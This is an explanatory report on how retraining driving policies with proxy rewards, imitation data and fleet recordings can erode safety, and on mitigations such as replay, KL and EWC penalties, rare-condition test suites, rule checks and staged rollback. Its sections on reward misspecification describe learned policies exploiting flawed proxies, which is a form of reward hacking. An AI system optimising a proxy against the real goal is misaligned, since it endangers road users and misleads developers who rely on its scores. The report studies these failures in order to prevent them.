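No training signal measures safety directly, so developers use substitutes such as smoothness, progress or similarity to human driving. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes an earlier classification of the ways a substitute can go wrong. A misweighting error gives the right quantities the wrong importance. An ontological error measures a different quantity from the one that matters, such as hard stops instead of danger. A scope error measures the right quantity in too few places, like the Tartu stop line that covered only the lanes entering the junction.

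A reward with the wrong weights can make the wet-road policy worse even on the roads in its own fleet data. With failures in 1% of stops, firm braking gains 0.02 per stop and loses 0.01 to failures. If a failure is really more than twice as bad as its penalty in the reward, firm braking does more harm than good, but fine-tuning still reinforces it.

In imitation learning, the label is whatever the human driver did, and human drivers break rules. In January 2026, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped. A policy trained to copy that traffic would learn to pass the stopped bus too.

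Even good human driving can be a misleading label, because a planner can learn to match it more closely and still drive worse. Li and colleagues also ran open-loop tests on the updated planners. PlanTF ended closer to the human paths than before in 6 of 12 runs, but its closed-loop score fell in all 12. The team then tried two release rules, each of which approved an update if it reduced a different measure of path error. Together the rules approved updates from seven runs, and all seven updated planners drove worse in closed loop than the original version, three of them by more than the test's margin of error.

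*LaWanle* (2026) describes a policy fine-tuned on data that showed how to recover after the simulator pushed the car off its path. The policy got better at handling such pushes, but on 57 turns in NVIDIA's AlpaSim, its pass rate was not clearly different from that of a policy given the same amount of ordinary training. All the fine-tuned versions left the road on more turns than the policy did before fine-tuning, between 6 and 11 compared with 1. The policy had learned to correct errors that the simulator injected, but this did not help with the errors it made itself.

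Developers may also be tempted to fine-tune a driving policy for passenger preferences instead of safety. *DriveDPO* (2025) notes that an earlier method, TrajHF, fine-tunes a policy to match the driving styles people prefer without explicitly considering safety. Feedback from riders who dislike slow approaches to junctions could teach such a policy to brake later, even on slippery roads, since few riders would know how slippery the road was.

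### Policies with equal scores

Two policies can pass the same tests for different reasons. For example, one might slow down on wet roads because it detects reflections on the asphalt, and another because it detects falling rain. If the simulator always shows both together, the policies get identical scores. After a shower, when the road is still wet, only the first policy slows down. Retraining could switch a policy from one cue to the other without changing its test results.

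This problem is called underspecification, because the training data and the tests allow several different solutions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) examined it in a range of applications. The researchers trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the order of the data. In every application they studied, the models did equally well on ordinary tests but differed on stress tests.

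Li and colleagues found something similar in driving. When they repeated a series of updates with another seed, one of the two resulting planners passed and the other failed in 4 to 13 of the 56 scenes. A typical PlanTF update also changed the result in 26–29% of the scenes outside the group the planner had just learned, even though the overall pass rate fell by no more than 6 percentage points. Across all 12 PlanTF runs, later updates turned 116 passes into failures and 117 failures into passes on previously learned groups, so a developer who looked only at the total would miss these changes.

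Some of these scenes may be borderline, so that a tiny difference in steering decides the result. Li and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the number of lost passes with the number that differ between two seeds. If an update loses no more passes than a change of seed does, the new data may not be the cause, though the losses still matter for the released car.

### Other drivers adapt to the car

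A policy's results can change even if its parameters do not, because people learn how automated cars behave. If these cars always brake for a vehicle that cuts in, other drivers have good reason to cut in more often and more closely.

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for this in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They compared 706 occasions when a driver cut in front of the Waymo car with 3,172 when a driver cut in front of another vehicle nearby:

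| | In front of a Waymo car | In front of another vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap at 40–65 km/h | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps below 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps below 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |

A difference of 2 m can matter. Suppose two cars are travelling at 52 km/h when the one in front brakes, and the one behind brakes equally hard half a second later. By the time both stop, the delay has shortened the gap between them by 7.2 m. A gap of 9.57 m leaves 2.4 m to spare, while a gap of 7.58 m leaves only 0.4 m. If a simulator's drivers behave as people do towards one another, the policy is trained on gaps that are too large.

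The study compares two groups of vehicles over the same period, so it does not show that drivers changed their behaviour over time. The Waymo cars may have been in different lanes or traffic. The very shortest gaps were also less common in front of them. The paper's median of 12.1 m for the smallest distance during the lane change is hard to reconcile with its other figures, because that distance should be no larger than the gap at the moment of entry. The result needs an independent check.

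Other research moderately supports the idea. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) describes field experiments in which people followed an automated car differently only when they could recognise it as one, which suggests that they were reacting to what they believed about the car. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reviews experiments in which drivers kept shorter distances behind automated cars, and others that suggest people might exploit these cars by merging abruptly. It also cites researchers who doubt these findings and attribute the reactions to trust in the technology rather than to how the car drives.

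If drivers cut in more often because the car yields, the fleet records more cut-ins, and a policy fine-tuned on those recordings may learn to yield even more readily. To break this cycle, a developer has to make the car more assertive, which has its own risks.

### Documented changes between released versions

Waymo's cars became noticeably more assertive in 2025. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), an article in the Wall Street Journal, collected accounts from San Francisco. A driver saw two Waymo cars change lanes in a tunnel at the same time. A pedestrian said a car began to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of it. Police in nearby San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn.

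Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, confirmed that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that the change was necessary to expand the service in San Francisco. For example, the cars will now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. Waymo did not explain whether it made the change through new training data, a different reward or hand-written rules.

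The rule-breaking is harder to explain. Bindley said in a radio interview carried by WUKY (2025) that Waymo had been clear that it did not intentionally make its cars bend the rules. Ludwick would not comment on individual incidents. The illegal U-turn could be a side effect of training for assertiveness or an older, unrelated fault. The accounts are also anecdotal, and Bindley's article gives no figures for how often such events occurred before and after the change.

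The school-bus fault was an unintended result of a software update. Waymo changed the prediction method, which then stopped working with another part of the software. Waymo did not state in its filing with NHTSA whether the change involved retraining a network, so learning is a possible but unconfirmed cause.

A 2021 Tesla recall shows how an ordinary software fault can look like a change in learned behaviour. On 23 October, Tesla released a new version of its Full Self-Driving software to drivers who were testing it. The next morning, customers reported false collision warnings and sudden emergency braking. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the update had disrupted communication between two computer chips when a car woke from a standby mode. The neural networks that process video then ran less consistently and produced wrong speed estimates for other vehicles.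 The report does not cite retraining as a cause. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

### Replaying old data

The most direct protection against forgetting is to mix old examples into the new training data. In the constructed wet-road example, a small amount is enough. If 4% of the wet stops come from the original simulation and 96% from the fleet, the share on slippery roads is

0.04 × 27% + 0.96 × 1% ≈ 2.04%

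This is just above the 2% at which gentle braking becomes the better choice. In practice a developer would use more, because a small error in the estimates could erase such a narrow margin.

Li and colleagues tested replay by storing 512 samples from each group after the planner had learned it. They combined it with adapters, small trainable layers added to a network whose other parameters stay fixed. They also tried gradient projection, which removes the part of each adjustment that would most affect the network's response to earlier groups. The table shows closed-loop scores from their main series of updates:

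| Version | PlanTF | Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 0.528 | 0.823 |
| All parameters retrained | 0.258 | 0.538 |
| Adapters only | 0.378 | 0.318 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | 0.828 |
| Adapters with gradient projection | 0.406 | 0.832 |

Replay and projection prevented Diffusion Planner's collapse, but adapters alone did not, even though they made up only 0.6% of its parameters. Changing only a small share of a model's parameters can evidently still change its behaviour a lot.

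Replay and gradient projection did not always prevent the damage. When the damaging group came first, the replay version collapsed too, because it had not yet stored any samples and the team had kept none from the original training. Later updates repaired most of the damage. With a different seed, the gradient projection version ended at 0.745, a measurable loss. On a larger set of 630 scenes, the replay and projection versions of Diffusion Planner scored 0.820 and 0.829, down from 0.851 before the updates. No update method measurably improved on the original planner in closed loop in any of the main experiment's 24 runs.

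Replay has also partly reduced forgetting in systems that predict how other road users will move. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) report an average reduction of 22.71% in *H2C*.

Replay protects behaviour only in the situations that a developer thought to keep. A team that stored ordinary wet stops but discarded the slippery ones as unrealistic would still lose gentle braking.

### Penalties for moving away from the earlier policy

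Another safeguard is to penalise the new policy for differing from the old one. *CARE-Drive* (2026), for example, penalises KL divergence from a reference policy while fine-tuning a planner by reinforcement learning.

The strength of the penalty is difficult to choose. Suppose the wet-road policy brakes firmly in 1% of stops before fine-tuning. If training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence D(π ‖ π_old), the new probability p of firm braking satisfies

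p / (1 − p) = (0.01/0.99) · e^(0.01/β)

where the 0.01 in the exponent is the net gain from firm braking in the fleet data. With β = 0.01, p rises only to 2.7%. With β = 0.001, it rises to 99.6%. The stronger penalty preserves gentle braking, but it would also block a useful change that gained the same 0.01 per stop.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) instead penalises changes to the parameters themselves. It adds a term proportional to

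Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the old value of parameter i, θᵢ is the new value and Fᵢ estimates how important the parameter was for the earlier data. Parameters that mattered little can change freely. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared EWC with other ways of refining a driving policy. EWC did well overall and limited general forgetting, but it left 39.6% of the hard cases unsolved, the highest share of any method in the comparison. The hard cases were the reason for retraining, so this is a serious drawback.

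Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) uses the old training data to estimate each parameter's importance, Fᵢ, and lets further training change less important parameters more freely. If slippery roads had almost no influence on the estimate, EWC would treat the parameters that handle them as unimportant and do little to protect them.

### Test suites that keep rare conditions

Whether testing catches the wet-road change depends on the friction values in the test suite. If the suite keeps the original range of 0.35 to 0.95, firm braking fails in about 27% of stops. Its chance of passing ten stops in a row is 0.73¹⁰, or about 4%, so even a ten-stop test will probably reveal the problem.

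A developer might recalibrate the suite to match the fleet data, which would make its average results more realistic, but firm braking would then fail in only 1% of stops and have a 37% chance of passing 100 stops without a failure. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 wet stops without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Even if a failure occurs, it can be missed in the average score, because firm braking earns 0.01 more per stop than gentle braking. The suite therefore has to count failures separately and compare them with those of the previous version.

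A developer can keep one test suite that matches how often conditions occur on real roads, to estimate the car's average performance, and another that over-represents dangerous conditions, to find regressions. Both need enough scenes to detect small changes. With 56 scenes, Li and colleagues could reliably detect only changes of about 0.14 to 0.17 in the closed-loop score. They estimate that detecting a change of 0.05 would take 63 to 90 scenes for each of the seven groups.

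A fixed test suite also becomes less useful if developers keep choosing the version that scores best on it. After many releases, the policy may suit those scenes more than the situations they represent. Li and colleagues kept one group of scenes out of all the updates to check whether the updates harmed performance elsewhere. On this group, the path error of Diffusion Planner with replay rose from 4.7 m to 7.9 m, even though replay had preserved most of what the planner learned from the other groups. Part of the increase may come from the change in parameter averaging.

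### Limits outside the learned policy

A separate program can block a plan that breaks a fixed rule, whatever the policy has learned. On wet roads, it could require every planned stop to be possible with μ = 0.35. From 50 km/h, the car would then have to begin braking at least 28 m before its stopping point, plus the distance it travels before the brakes act. The fine-tuned policy's plan to stop in 19.3 m would fail this check. The rule should apply only to planned stops, because in an emergency the car needs to brake as hard as it can.

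The advantage of such a rule is that retraining the policy does not change it. The rule still depends, however, on other parts of the software. If retrained perception software classifies a wet road as dry, the program will apply the wrong limit. The school-bus fault arose from this kind of dependence. Engineers therefore need to test the whole system after each update, including the parts they did not change.

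### Staged release and rollback

If a fault gets through testing, a staged release limits how many cars have it, and a rollback restores the earlier version. Tesla's 2021 fault was a favourable case because the release went to a limited group of 11,704 cars and drivers noticed the false braking at once. Within hours of the first reports, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On the others, it restored an earlier version, switched off the affected functions, or both. Tesla had a corrected version ready within two days of the original release.

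Waymo's school-bus fault took much longer to correct than Tesla's. About two months passed between the wide release of the faulty version and the last installation of the corrected one, even though Waymo sent out the correction outside its normal release schedule. Cars encounter stopped school buses much less often than they make the ordinary drives on which Tesla's fault appeared, and an empty robotaxi has no passenger to report a problem.

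The hypothetical wet-road fault would appear only in wet conditions. If 100 cars received the new version during a dry week, they would make no wet stops and the release would appear successful. On a rainy day, if each car made 50 wet stops, the fleet would make 5,000 and overrun about 50 times. Most of those overruns might end without a crash, so the company would discover them only if its monitoring compared planned and actual stopping distances. A staged release therefore has to include driving in the relevant conditions as well as a certain total distance.

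Rollback has drawbacks too. It removes any improvements in the new version, and Tesla temporarily left some drivers without automatic emergency braking. Other drivers may also continue to cut in closely after the car has returned to its earlier behaviour.

### When real data corrects the simulator

Developers retrain their policies because simulators are wrong in ways that real driving can reveal. For example, a policy trained in a simulator without anti-lock brakes might avoid full braking on wet roads. Fine-tuning on recordings of real emergency stops could correct this, but keeping the policy close to the behaviour it learned in simulation would preserve the error.

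*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) describes a way to concentrate training on a policy's weaknesses. The policy drives until an expert has to take over. The training program then uses the moments before the takeover, the expert's correction, and trial and error in a reconstruction of the scene. According to the paper, repeated rounds of this process progressively improved the policy's driving. This method selects situations that the policy handled badly, whereas the method of Li and colleagues adds groups of recordings regardless of how well the policy already drove in them.

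The fleet data in the wet-road example may also be accurate. If only 1% of wet roads are really that slippery, and the reward penalises failures in proportion to their harm, firm braking is better on average and the simulated policy was too cautious. The change is harmful if the fleet data leaves out slippery roads that the car will later encounter, or if the reward penalises failures too lightly.

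A policy that estimates grip well could brake firmly on the 99% of wet roads with enough grip and gently on the rest. This would gain about 0.02 per stop with no failures, twice the net gain from braking firmly everywhere. The policy could learn how common each surface is from fleet data, while simulation could supply the slippery stops that the fleet rarely records.
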